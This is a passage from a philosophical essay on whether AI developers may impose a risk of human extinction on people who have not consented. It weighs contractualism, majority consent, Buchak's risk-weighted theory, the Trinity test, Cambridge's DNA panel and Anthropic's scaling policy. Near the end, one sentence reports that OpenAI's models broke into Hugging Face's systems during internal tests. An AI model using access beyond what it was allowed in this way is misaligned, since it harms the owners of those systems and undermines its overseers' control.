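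Judging beforehand can also give troubling results. In an example from Hansson, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas outside, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. On average, the first option kills 0.9 people and the second kills 10. A contractualist who judges beforehand has to release the gas, because the repairman's objection is much stronger than any neighbour's. Hansson thinks a rational person could choose this to avoid treating the repairman unfairly, but ten deaths are a lot to accept for that reason.

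We can judge by the outcome without excusing people who get lucky. Hansson describes an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before a heavy load crosses it, although the bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. Most people would say she acted wrongly even if the bridge holds.

Whether we judge objections before or after the outcome matters less for the 10 percent AI project than it does for planes. If eight billion people each ran a separate 10 percent risk of death, about 800 million would almost certainly die. But the AI project would kill either everyone or no one, so there is a 90 percent chance that nobody will die from it. A contractualist who judges by outcomes, but weights each objection by the chance that somebody will end up with it, therefore gives the objection to being killed the same 10 percent weight as one who judges beforehand.

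A healthy 20-year-old can object to a 10 percent chance of losing perhaps sixty years of life. Someone with a fatal illness can object that forbidding the project would take away a 90 percent chance of a cure. If no safer treatment will arrive in time, the sick person seems to have the stronger objection, so contractualism would permit the project. This is surprising because people usually expect the theory to protect individuals from such gambles.

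The result depends on two premises. The first is that the patient has no safer chance of a cure, which is false if ordinary medicine or a less dangerous AI system could find one. The second is that different people's objections can't be added together. If they can't, a 10 percent risk to one healthy 20-year-old counts the same as a 10 percent risk to all eight billion people, because no one's own objection gets stronger when others share the danger. It's hard to believe that a sick person's claim to a cure could justify imposing that risk on everyone as easily as on one person.

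### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though other considerations can sometimes override it. He looks for those considerations by proposing a rule, finding a case where it gives the wrong result, and revising the rule.

| A risk is acceptable only if | Problem |
|---|---|
| It brings someone a greater benefit | A factory may endanger its neighbours to benefit people elsewhere |
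| It brings the person at risk a greater benefit | Strangers may not drive |
| It does so directly, or several people run the same risk and the arrangement benefits that person | People cannot exchange different kinds of risk |
| It belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | One class may do all the dangerous work for almost no gain |
| It belongs to an equitable system of that kind | Hansson's own proposal |

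The third rule would allow drivers to endanger each other, but Hansson also wants to allow less direct exchanges. Suppose the people near one factory don't use its products but buy those of a second factory, whose neighbours buy from the first. Each group runs a risk for the other's benefit. The fourth rule allows this, and the fifth adds that everyone must get a fair share of the advantages. Hansson's later book, *The Ethics of Risk*, has a chapter on such fair exchanges.

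Risk analysts usually add up everybody's benefits and check that they exceed the total risk. Under Hansson's rule, someone who exposes a particular person to a risk must give sufficient reasons for exposing that person, even if the risk is worth taking overall.

Ms Smith might well gain from the 10 percent project. If success would give her 1,400 years and she values them all equally, 10 percent is far below her limit. But if extra years add so little that her limit is 3.5 percent, the project makes her worse off. Hansson's rule doesn't specify who should judge her advantage. If Ms Smith does, her sincere refusal alone could block the project, as it could under a universal veto, but if somebody else does, they may impose a gamble that she has good reason to reject.

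Whether she gains also depends on the alternative. Building superintelligence now at a 10 percent risk might be better for her than never building it, but it would probably be worse than building it ten years later at a 2 percent risk, unless she is old or ill. Hansson's proposal permits the project if everyone gains compared with the right alternative and the gains are fairly divided, so most of the argument would be about which alternative is the right one.

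The comparison with driving also fails. Drivers give each other permission to impose the same small risk, and traffic carries on after a fatal accident. People could not give each other permission to risk extinction in the same way. If seven companies each took an independent 10 percent risk of extinction, humanity would probably not survive. The total harm from traffic is also fairly predictable because there are so many journeys, which Hansson considers a reason to regulate traffic by its average results. He points out that this reasoning fails for a nuclear war, because no number of good decisions elsewhere would offset it. It fails for extinction too, which would also end every other exchange.

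### Roulette or surgery

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He called this "a total dereliction of duty", according to Bove (2026) in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. Russell mainly blames governments because he believes each company's chief executive would like to stop racing but can't do so alone.

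Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, while the patient may have only months to live without surgery. He argues that people who decline superintelligence will also die, just more slowly.

Bostrom is right that the benefits and the alternative matter. A gun with ten chambers and one bullet carries the same 10 percent risk as the AI project, but surviving the shot doesn't lengthen anyone's life. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, and nothing else could, accepting a 10 percent risk might be prudent for many people, as it would be for the heart patient.

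But most people could wait longer than the heart patient for a more skilful surgeon, a possibility Bostrom also mentions. Surgery is therefore a much better comparison for people who are dying now than for healthy teenagers.

Showing that an operation is prudent doesn't give the surgeon permission to perform it. If a surgeon operated on a competent patient who had refused, the patient would have a serious complaint even if the operation went perfectly. Bostrom says the choice depends partly on the patient's tolerance for risk and how much they value future years. One reason surgeons have to ask the patient is that they can't learn these things from a scan.

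Plato used medicine to argue the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued against democracy by saying that the sick must go to a physician, and people who want to be governed must likewise go to someone able to govern. It also says that people now commonly reject both his politics and his medical ethics. Plato inferred authority from expertise, which is the inference David Estlund objected to, and doctors no longer have the kind of authority Plato had in mind.

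Häggström thinks Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". That seems harsh, because Bostrom asks in his paper when superintelligence would benefit people, and says the answer doesn't settle what anyone should do. The charge would be fairer against a developer who used the paper to justify launching superintelligence.

Doctors sometimes treat people who haven't agreed to it. The philosopher David Enoch describes an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion to survive. She can't consent, but it seems to matter that she would if she could, and Enoch defends the moral importance of such hypothetical consent. This argument doesn't help AI companies much, because most people can say whether they consent. In a September 2026 poll, most Americans surveyed wanted the companies to slow down or stop. Small children and future generations can't answer, so somebody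 has to decide for them, but it is hard to see why that should be the company that wants to take the risk.

Another difference between surgery and superintelligence does help Bostrom's argument. A surgeon can treat the patients who agree and leave the others alone. Suppose instead that ten patients in one ward have the same fatal illness, and the only treatment is a gas that will reach all of them, with a 90 percent chance of curing them all and a 10 percent chance of killing them all. Nine patients beg for it and one refuses. The doctor may kill someone who said no if she releases the gas, but if she doesn't, the other nine will die of an illness she could probably have cured.

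### The deaths that delay would cause

The case of those nine patients is the best reply to the demand for consent. Outside the ward, people in a similar position will die of cancer, heart disease or old age before superintelligence arrives, and they never agreed to wait. Bostrom argues that humanity has no risk-free option, since people are already dying without superintelligence. If an AI company needs people's consent to endanger them, perhaps anyone who wants to delay AI also needs consent from the people who would die because of the delay.

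Hansson's own argument partly supports this reply. He writes that actual consent is of little help when every option carries a risk and everyone claims a right to avoid the risks that others prefer. If a healthy person could veto building AI and a dying person could veto waiting, neither option would be allowed.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that other considerations can override the requirement of consent to solar geoengineering. If they are right, the same might be true of a technology that could end most disease. But such an argument needs good evidence that the technology would save more people than it endangers.

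A rough count suggests that a short delay would save lives. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and about 62 million people die each year from all causes. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those yearly deaths from the day it launched, a delay that removed the whole risk would have to last about 13 years before it led to as many deaths as it prevented. If the delay only halved the risk, it would break even after six and a half years. Since no technology would prevent every death at once, the real break-even times should be longer. But a delay of fifty years, or one that did nothing for safety, could easily lead to more deaths among people alive today than it prevented.

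Counting deaths treats them all alike, but many people think killing is worse than letting die. A company that decides not to build superintelligence may disappoint people with cancer who hoped for a cure, but it leaves them in the danger they were already in, whereas building adds a new danger. People who judge actions only by their consequences will reject this distinction, but those who accept it have a good answer to a developer who claims that stopping would be as much of an imposition as continuing.

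This answer is weaker for a government that bans the technology, because the government would be preventing willing people from getting help that others want to provide. A dying person could reasonably see the ban as something done to them. The government would reply that it can't allow the treatment without endangering everyone else. That is a serious reason for a ban, but the dying person would still have lost something.

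Nozick discusses a similar case, in which a society forbids someone with epilepsy to drive because of the danger to others. He argues that the people who become safer should compensate the person who can no longer drive, perhaps by helping to pay for taxis. But he doesn't think a factory's neighbours owe the owner anything for refusing to let him use an unusually dangerous process. On this reasoning, the public wouldn't have to compensate AI companies for lost profits. It might owe something to patients who are harmed by a delay, such as far more money for ordinary medical research, which would also save some of them.

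Even if building and waiting both impose deaths, being able to build doesn't give someone the right to choose between them. The doctor in the ward faces a real dilemma, but a drug company's sales representative may not settle it by opening the valve. Because every option harms somebody who didn't choose it, it matters even more that the person deciding has some right to do so.

### Consent from a majority of the world

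In a 2025 paper, Häggström looks for a position between giving everyone a veto and requiring no consent at all. He writes that at first glance it seems immoral for Sam Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. But he sees the problem with giving everyone a veto, and concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit engineering projects that affect whole societies.

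He wants the companies to have "democratically legitimate collective consent" before they go ahead, which would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject. In August 2025 he thought neither existed. Part of his argument doesn't depend on extinction. Even if the companies' plans succeed, he expects them to cause havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society, which he considers unjust if nobody has clearly agreed to it.

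In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström considers "consent from a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't say how large a solid majority is. He thinks requiring consent from literally everyone would amount to a total ban, which even he finds "a bit much". An American election wouldn't meet his minimum, however well informed the voters were, because most of the world's people couldn't vote in it.

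He still calls this informed consent, although he had found in an earlier paper that the medical idea fits such projects badly. It is closer to a public authorisation. If 60 percent of the world's people agreed to the 10 percent project, they would impose its risk on 3.2 billion others who had refused it or were too young to understand it.

In the ward, nine of the ten patients would vote for the gas. Majority rule lets them have it, whereas a universal veto would leave them to die. Majority rule also stops a doctor from releasing the gas when nine patients refuse. No single patient or doctor can decide for everybody, which is a real advantage over leaving the decision about superintelligence to one person or company.

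Even majority consent wouldn't justify every gamble. Nine patients couldn't fairly vote to risk a tenth patient's life to cure their own mild headaches. Häggström can accept this limit, because he presents majority consent as the least that developers should obtain. The majority would also owe the people it outvoted a real effort to reduce the danger first and a fair share of the project's benefits. It would also have to know that an estimate of "10 percent" might be badly wrong on a subject this uncertain.

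Häggström asks for a majority before anyone builds superintelligence, but not before anyone delays it. A supporter of faster development could call that unfair, since waiting also leads to deaths. But there is good reason to treat the two differently, because voters who choose to wait can reverse their decision the following year, which they couldn't do after a launch that killed everyone. That reversal would still come too late for anyone who died during the wait.

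## Whose attitude to risk should guide a choice made for everyone

People who agree on a gamble's odds and benefits can still disagree about taking it, as the developer and the cautious citizen do, because some give the worst outcome more weight than others do. A vote would show how many people accept the gamble, but a decision made for all of them has to use somebody's weighting or a mixture of several people's.

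### How much the worst outcome counts

In the earlier choice between 40 more years of life for certain and a gamble on either 60 more years or immediate death, someone who goes by the average number of years would accept up to a 33 percent chance of death.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may be much more cautious than that, even if every year of life is worth the same to them. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, sets out a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, it gives

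$$\text{value} = u(\text{worst}) + r(p)\,[\,u(\text{best}) - u(\text{worst})\,]$$

Here $u$ is how much the person values an outcome and $p$ is the chance of the best one. The person is sure to get at least the worst outcome, so its value counts in full. The risk function $r(p)$ is the weight the person gives to the possible improvement on it. This weight must be 0 when $p$ is 0 and 1 when $p$ is 1, and it can't fall as $p$ rises.

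If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives the ordinary average. Someone with $r(p) = p^2$ who knows the best outcome has an 80 percent chance gives it only 64 percent of the weight. If death counts as zero, they accept the gamble when $60p^2 > 40$, which requires $p$ to be above 0.816, so they would accept up to an 18 percent chance of death.

The table applies the formula to four attitudes. The last column replaces the 60 years with the 1,400 that Bostrom imagines. The alternative in every case is a guaranteed 40 years.

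| Attitude | $r(p)$ | Highest acceptable risk for 60 years | Highest acceptable risk for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | $p^{0.5}$ | 56% | 99.9% |
| Neutral | $p$ | 33% | 97% |
| Cautious | $p^2$ | 18% | 83% |
| Very cautious | $p^{2.5}$ | 15% | 76% |

Buchak thinks none of these four people has made a mistake. Knowing how good and how likely each outcome is doesn't tell a person how to combine them into a single judgment, and she sees no special reason to prefer the average. People have to trade off making sure that things don't go too badly against keeping a chance that they go very well. But she thinks caution can be consistent and still unreasonable, as with a woman who never leaves home because she might crash the car. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) guesses that the limit of reasonable caution is close to caring five times as much about the worse half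 of the possibilities as about the better half. The very cautious person in the table comes close to that ratio.

These differences matter little for small, repeated gambles. Buchak imagines a choice between a certain $4 and a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing. A cautious person might take the $4 if there is only one toss, but over hundreds of tosses almost everybody should take the gamble, because it is nearly certain to average about $5 per toss. Differences in attitude matter most for gambles that people take only once and whose worst outcome is far worse than the rest, such as a gamble on extinction.

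Even so, a reasonable attitude to risk can't explain very low thresholds by itself. A person who values every year equally would need an $r(p)$ of about $p^{40}$ to refuse any risk above 1 percent for the 60 years, and that function gives almost no weight to the better half of the possibilities. If Buchak's guess about the limit is roughly right, people who would accept only a tiny risk must have other reasons. They may value extra years less, or care about what extinction would do to everyone else.

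We can't tell which reason a person has from their answer to a single gamble. Someone with $r(p) = p^2$ would accept a risk of at most 18 percent, and so would someone whose $g$ is 0.5, for whom extra years are worth less and less.

### Buchak's rule for choosing on behalf of others

Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance whose shoulder is sore, with a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle equally likely to be the cause. Heat would relieve a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and give a pulled muscle mild relief. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but she thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance if you don't know how he feels about such risks.

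Under her general rule, the Risk Principle, you should choose for another person using their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume they have the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In the choice between 40 sure years and a gamble on 60, you would then accept at most about a 15 percent chance of losing the gamble for a stranger, even if you would accept 33 percent for yourself.

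The argument is about how you could justify your choice afterwards. If the heat leaves your acquaintance in agony, "it might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible, whereas "it might have been a pulled muscle" is a decent answer if the ice fails to help. According to Buchak, this is because people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification than people who end up fairly well off. Nobody can fault you for choosing an option that no reasonable person would find too risky. But people who end up fairly well off are still owed some justification when another choice would have been better for them, so the rule doesn't depend only on the worst outcome. A large enough benefit, or a small enough chance of harm, can outweigh the danger.

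She contrasts attitudes to risk with tastes. If you are buying ice cream for a friend and know only that most people prefer chocolate, you may as well buy chocolate. But learning that most people would take a dangerous gamble doesn't entitle you to take it for a stranger if a sizeable minority would refuse.

Buchak applies the rule to climate policy, where the people most at risk haven't been born, so nobody can ask them how much risk they would accept. In her simplified example, unrestricted industry carries a 5 percent chance of extreme warming, and limiting emissions cuts that to 1 percent. For future people, extreme warming scores –10,000. Without it, they score 500 under the industrial policy and 0 under the limits. On average, they do better under the industrial policy, which scores –25, than under the limits, which score –100. With the risk-averse weighting $r(p) = p^{2.5}$, the industrial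 policy scores about –764 and the limits about –248, so the limits are much better for them. Since there are at least as many future people as present ones and they have more to lose, she concludes that policy should be very cautious.

Developers could ask living people about their attitudes to risk, so they can't claim the same ignorance about them. Under Buchak's rule, a developer should follow the public's answers if it has asked, and otherwise assume the public is cautious. Her rule gives no support to a chief executive who chooses for everyone by his own attitude to risk because he finds it reasonable.

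### Whether caution should be the default

Buchak says she doesn't know why a person may complain that a choice was too risky but not that it was too cautious, but she argues that people already behave this way. For example, if the back seatbelts in a carpool are broken, the driver needs everyone's permission to set off without fixing them, but nobody's permission to fix them and arrive late.

The example is persuasive because being late does little harm. When caution means that people die of diseases the technology might have cured, they seem to have as strong a complaint as anyone. The rule allows for this to some extent, because it applies caution to the person's actual prospects. Someone with one year left who could gain 60 would accept a risk of up to 81 percent even with Buchak's very cautious attitude. The difficulty comes when the launch also endangers healthy people, for whom the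 same attitude sets a far lower limit.

Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, goes further and argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a gamble for another person that is worse on average than the safe option. She finds this easiest to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options, because a gamble may then be their only chance of a minimally decent life. The survey article *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) notes that another philosopher, Jonker, instead treats vulnerable people's weak position as a strong reason for caution. Most people alive today have better options than Hecht's vulnerable person, so her argument is a poor defence of gambling on everyone's behalf.

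The survey also questions whether attitudes to risk deserve the same respect as people's goals. If you always pick the left one of two identical lettuces, somebody shopping for you has no duty to do the same. If an attitude to risk is likewise only a way of pursuing what you want, an agent who pursues the same things more boldly may not wrong you. You might even be a cautious person who likes having a daring agent. But if safety matters to you for its own sake, a gamble you didn't want deprives you of something even when it turns out well. Each description plausibly fits some people. The comparison with lettuces is hard to take seriously when extinction is at stake, because many people would regard their refusal to gamble with their children's lives as central to who they are.

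Applying caution also requires deciding which outcome is worst. If it is extinction, caution counts against a dangerous launch. But humanity's survival also carries risks, since the future might contain a great deal of misery. In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen discusses the claim that a cautious default for future people makes preventing extinction less desirable for this reason. He raises objections to that reasoning, but it shows that a rule of caution doesn't settle much until people agree on which outcomes it should guard against.

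### When everyone prefers the plan that is sure to turn out worse

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that a group can go wrong by respecting its members' stated attitudes to risk, even though doing so seems obviously right. As *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) describes his dilemma, sometimes the only choice is between acts that everybody likes less and acts that are sure to turn out worse.

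Suppose Ann is cautious and Ben is bold. A coin toss determines how many extra years of life they get under each of two plans.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 20, Ben 10 | Ann 0, Ben 10 |
| B | Ann 9, Ben 20 | Ann 9, Ben 0 |

Ann prefers Plan B, which gives her nine sure years, to Plan A, which gives her 20 years if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Ben also prefers Plan B, which gives him that same gamble, to Plan A, which gives him ten sure years. But anyone who cares equally about Ann and Ben should prefer the result of Plan A however the coin lands. Under either plan, one person gets 20 years on heads and nothing on tails, while the other gets ten years under Plan A and nine under Plan B.

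The conflict depends on Ann and Ben having different attitudes to risk. If Ben were as cautious as Ann, he would want the ten certain years in Plan A, and if Ann were as bold as Ben, she would want the gamble in Plan A.

Any group whose members differ like this, whether a family or a parliament, can face a choice where it must overrule what everyone wants, choose a plan it knows will turn out worse, or stop judging results by how well people do regardless of who they are.

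Applying the same attitude to risk to everyone avoids the plan that is sure to turn out worse, but it overrules Ann and Ben when they agree. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel criticises Buchak's approach partly because it can override unanimous preferences.

Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, considers letting something besides welfare count. In his example, one medicine will fully cure one of two patients, decided by a coin toss, and another will half cure both. Two bold patients would want the first medicine, and two cautious patients would want the second. A doctor who follows their wishes must sometimes rank one full cure above two half cures and sometimes below, though the patients' health is the same in both cases. Cibinel shows that theories that allow this either neglect welfare in some important way or favour some people over others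 because of their attitudes to risk, even in choices that involve no risk. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* proposes a solution that focuses on the complaints each person could make.

It seems right to let two people who understand the plans have Plan B, since each gets the prospect they wanted. A government would find it harder to defend choosing Plan B for millions, because it would know in advance that another plan would leave people better off overall.

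Blessenohl's dilemma wouldn't arise for a gamble in which everyone always shares the same fate. A plan that turned out better in every case would then be better for each person in every case, so everyone would prefer it. But a successful AI project would affect people differently. Some might get a cure in time and others might lose their jobs, so a group trying to distribute these prospects according to people's attitudes to risk could face the same choice as Ann and Ben.

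### Combining five thresholds

A compromise attitude to risk for a whole society is also hard to construct. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, starts from two natural requirements. Society should be more cautious when individuals are, and it should prefer one gamble to another when everybody does. He proves that society's attitude must then always match one particular person's, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same.

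Agreeing on one limit for one gamble is a more modest aim. Suppose five people consider the same project, with the same benefits and alternatives. The highest chances of extinction they would accept are 0, 0, 1, 5 and 25 percent. The table shows the limit each of four rules would set based on these answers, and how many people would face more risk than they accept if the project's risk were exactly at that limit.

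| Rule | Limit | People facing more than they accept | Limit if the boldest person says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0% | None | 0% |
| Median | 1% | Two | 1% |
| Mean | 6.2% | Four | 21.2% |
| Highest | 25% | Four | 100% |

The lowest threshold protects everyone from a risk they reject, but it lets one refusal outweigh any benefit to the others. Buchak considers a rule of this kind, which forbids any risk that someone in the group would refuse. She finds some merit in it but doesn't endorse it, because it ignores less cautious people. Like a universal veto, it favours those who want no project at all.

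Leaving out unreasonable answers would make the rule less strict. Buchak would call it unreasonable to consider only the worst outcome. Without the two zeros, the lowest threshold is 1 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 10.3 percent. But a person might answer zero because they think nobody should gamble with humanity's survival, which is a moral objection rather than an extreme attitude to risk. So whoever decides which answers are reasonable has a lot of power over the result.

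The median gives the same answer as a majority vote, because three of the five would accept a 1 percent risk and only two would accept anything higher. The median treats people equally and makes exaggeration pointless, since the limit stays at 1 percent even if the boldest person claims to accept certain death. The people in the middle gain most. The rule doesn't account for how strongly the others feel, and it exposes the two who said zero to a risk they refused. Requiring four of the five to agree would lower the limit to zero.

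The mean reflects how far apart people are, but it assumes that one person's willingness to accept a large risk can offset other people's refusal. The boldest person supplies 25 of the 31 points that go into the mean. Bold people can also exaggerate more effectively than cautious ones, because nobody can name a threshold below zero.

Because of the unilateralist's curse, the highest threshold applies when any of the five can go ahead alone, even if no one defends that threshold.

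Some philosophers would combine attitudes instead of thresholds. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Scharding has proposed that a public risk is justifiable if it would be acceptable under the population's average attitude to risk. Buchak notes that using the typical or median attitude would give extra weight to the very best outcomes as well as the very worst. Applied to AI, it could give extra weight to the prospect of a 1,400-year life as well as to the risk of extinction.

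For a danger that everyone shares, the median seems easier to defend than the mean, because one enthusiast can't drag it upwards.

### How people take risks for others

Who decides matters partly because people mostly don't choose for others as those others would choose for themselves. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a finding that what people choose for others bears little relation to what they predict those others would choose. So even a developer who knew exactly how much risk the public would accept might not act on that knowledge.

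People don't consistently take more or less risk for others than for themselves. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 effect sizes from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. A second meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), covers studies with results in both directions, and any average difference is very small.

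Batteux and colleagues found that the results behind this average depended on what the choice was about and whether it concerned gains or losses. In medicine, people tend to accept less risk for others than for themselves. When deciding for someone else, they are more likely to choose a treatment that protects against a deadly illness, but also more likely to refuse one that might itself kill. Advanced AI could both prevent deaths and cause them, so these results don't show whether people would be more or less willing to accept it for others than for themselves.

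One explanation is that people choose for others according to what their society values. Earlier experiments had found that people take more risk for others than for themselves in situations where risk-taking is valued. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) found the reverse for physical safety, where people value caution. If the same thing happens inside companies, a developer whose colleagues admire boldness may take more risk on the public's behalf than one whose colleagues admire restraint.

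Fear of blame may also make people careful when they choose for others. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* starts from the idea that they expect blame if things go badly, and so prefer sure gains. There is some evidence that people take fewer risks for others when they have to answer for the result, but nobody would have to answer for extinction.

Many of these experiments used money, and results about money are a poor guide to choices about lives. Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* describes a study of gambles in which people were cautious when they would probably win. They would pay only $63 on average for a 90 percent chance of $100, which is worth $90 on average. But they were willing to take risks when they would probably lose, and would pay $10 for a 5 percent chance of $100, which is worth $5 on average.

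Yeo looked for the same pattern in moral judgments about lives and didn't find it. In one case, a ship's captain finds 50 people stranded in a storm. The captain can attempt a rescue with a 90 percent chance of saving all 50 and a 10 percent chance of saving nobody, or save 45 for certain, chosen by lottery. In another version, the risky rescue has a 10 percent chance of success and the sure one saves five. A second case involves a bystander and a toxic gas leak. Participants said whether the captain or bystander must gamble, must take the sure option, or may do either. Their answers didn't change detectably with the probability.

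The least popular answer in both cases was that the person must take the sure option. This fits poorly with Buchak's view that people already expect caution on behalf of strangers. But only 201 people gave usable answers, because about half of the participants failed an attention check, and the tendency away from caution was not quite statistically significant. The cautious answer was more popular when the choice was between two antidotes for one poisoned stranger, where the three answers were about equally common.

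In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed studies of a related question, whether people especially dislike risks that could kill many at once. Someone with this aversion would choose ten certain deaths over a 1 percent chance of a thousand, though both average ten deaths. Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against such an aversion than for it.

Yeo's findings do not show that people are willing to gamble with human survival. A society that loses a thousand people can recover, and in the storm scenario at least one person, even if only the captain, is certain or nearly certain to survive. Yeo also tested no probability below 10 percent, and suggests that judgments might differ for much smaller chances of much larger losses.

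## Who could authorise the risk, and how present arrangements compare

Even if researchers knew exactly how much risk people would accept for themselves and for others, someone would still have to decide whether a particular AI project stays within that limit. A developer could survey the public, adopt the median answer and go ahead, but everyone would then depend on the developer to interpret the survey fairly and estimate the project's risk honestly.

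### What an authorisation would need

Suppose a company asks for permission to build an AI system with a 10 percent risk of causing human extinction. Whoever gives permission must have some right to decide for the people exposed, and four conditions seem necessary for that right.

The decision-makers should answer to the people they endanger. A politician who can lose an election has a reason to care how voters see the danger. The head of a company answers mainly to investors. According to Bove, Stuart Russell thinks investors would immediately oust an AI chief executive who stopped development alone.

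People should also know what the company wants them to accept. They would need its estimate of the risk, the evidence behind it, the expected benefits and what would probably happen if the project waited. Publishing this information would let outsiders find mistakes. Some details, such as how a model could help someone make a weapon, should stay secret, so independent inspectors would have to read them on the public's behalf.

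Somebody other than the company must be able to refuse, or the company isn't really asking for permission. With AI, the refusal may have to come before training, because a model can do damage before its developer releases it, whereas a finished nuclear reactor is harmless until someone loads the fuel. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests.

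The decision should also be open to review, since estimates of the danger will change. Permission could expire unless voters or their representatives renewed it. Because extinction is irreversible, approval would have to come in stages, with a new decision before each more dangerous step.

A body that met all four conditions could still make a terrible choice. The conditions are also demanding, and hardly any government has met them for its nuclear weapons, which endanger people worldwide. This could mean that the standard is unrealistic, or equally that those governments never had the right to impose that danger.

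### Secret calculations before Trinity

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the sea. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He and Robert Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it couldn't ignite the air or the sea.

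A numerical threshold first appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. He apparently said that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three in a million chance means roughly 7,000 expected deaths. A 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times as large as a three in a million risk.

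The physicists probably never used this threshold. Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's idea in 1942, wrote in 1976 that there had never been a probability of three in a million, because the reaction was impossible. The technical report by Teller and two colleagues doesn't give a probability either. They compared the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose, and found that the losses were always greater. Their report is dated August 1946, a year after the test, though work on the problem had started long before.

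So the physicists seem to have relied on a margin of safety instead of an acceptable probability. The calculation itself could still have been wrong, and secrecy meant that few people could check it. Nine years later, American weapon designers overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients of their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which made it explode with two and a half times the expected force.

The Trinity test met almost none of the conditions for legitimate authorisation. General Leslie Groves ran the project under the secretary of war, and most members of Congress who voted for the money didn't know what it was for. The public heard about the bomb only when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima, three weeks after the test. Fear of a German bomb had driven much of the early work, but Germany surrendered two months before Trinity.

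### A citizens' panel in Cambridge

A 1976 dispute about genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, went very differently. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately hazardous experiments with recombinant DNA, but some of its biologists objected that the work might create dangerous microbes. After public hearings, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended, and the city appointed a panel of residents to study the matter.

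None of the panel's members worked on recombinant DNA. They included a nurse who was also a nun, a structural engineer, a doctor and the owner of a heating-oil business. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under conditions stricter than the federal ones. Laboratories would have to check that their bacteria weren't resistant to common antibiotics, for example, and try to detect any that escaped. The panel wrote that the pursuit of knowledge couldn't justify a public risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

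The council turned most of this into law the following month, created a committee to oversee the research, and kept a ban on the most hazardous class of experiments. In 1981 the city extended its rules to private companies, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

The residents most exposed had elected the people who decided, who heard the evidence in public and could have refused. The decision-makers said yes, which counts against the fear that asking the public must end in a veto.

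AI developers have less basis for judging the risk than the physicists had before Trinity. Teller and his colleagues could use well-tested laws of physics to compare energy gained with energy lost, but nobody has a theory that would show whether a superintelligent system will stay under control. AI leaders also estimate the danger to be thousands of times higher than the limit attributed to Compton. They have at least said so in public, so people can object, but nobody has to heed those objections.

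The Cambridge method is hard to copy because a dangerous AI system wouldn't stay in one city. Harvard's neighbours could speak for most of the people at immediate risk, but San Francisco's residents are a tiny fraction of the people OpenAI and Anthropic might endanger. A company could also move its work elsewhere if a city turned it away. Cambridge could allow modest experiments and watch what happened, but doing the same with AI is useful only if early systems show signs of what later ones will do.

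### What the companies' own rules provide

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Each report must explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks, and why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision without needing approval from the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, unless the case for going ahead rests heavily on the danger from rivals' models.

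Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the Trust has been able to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, which is valuable, but they can't stop a model. Unless the Trust requests a review, one is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that could automate or greatly speed up AI research and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

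Anthropic can change its limits, as it did when it dropped its promise to pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, but people outside the company have no vote.

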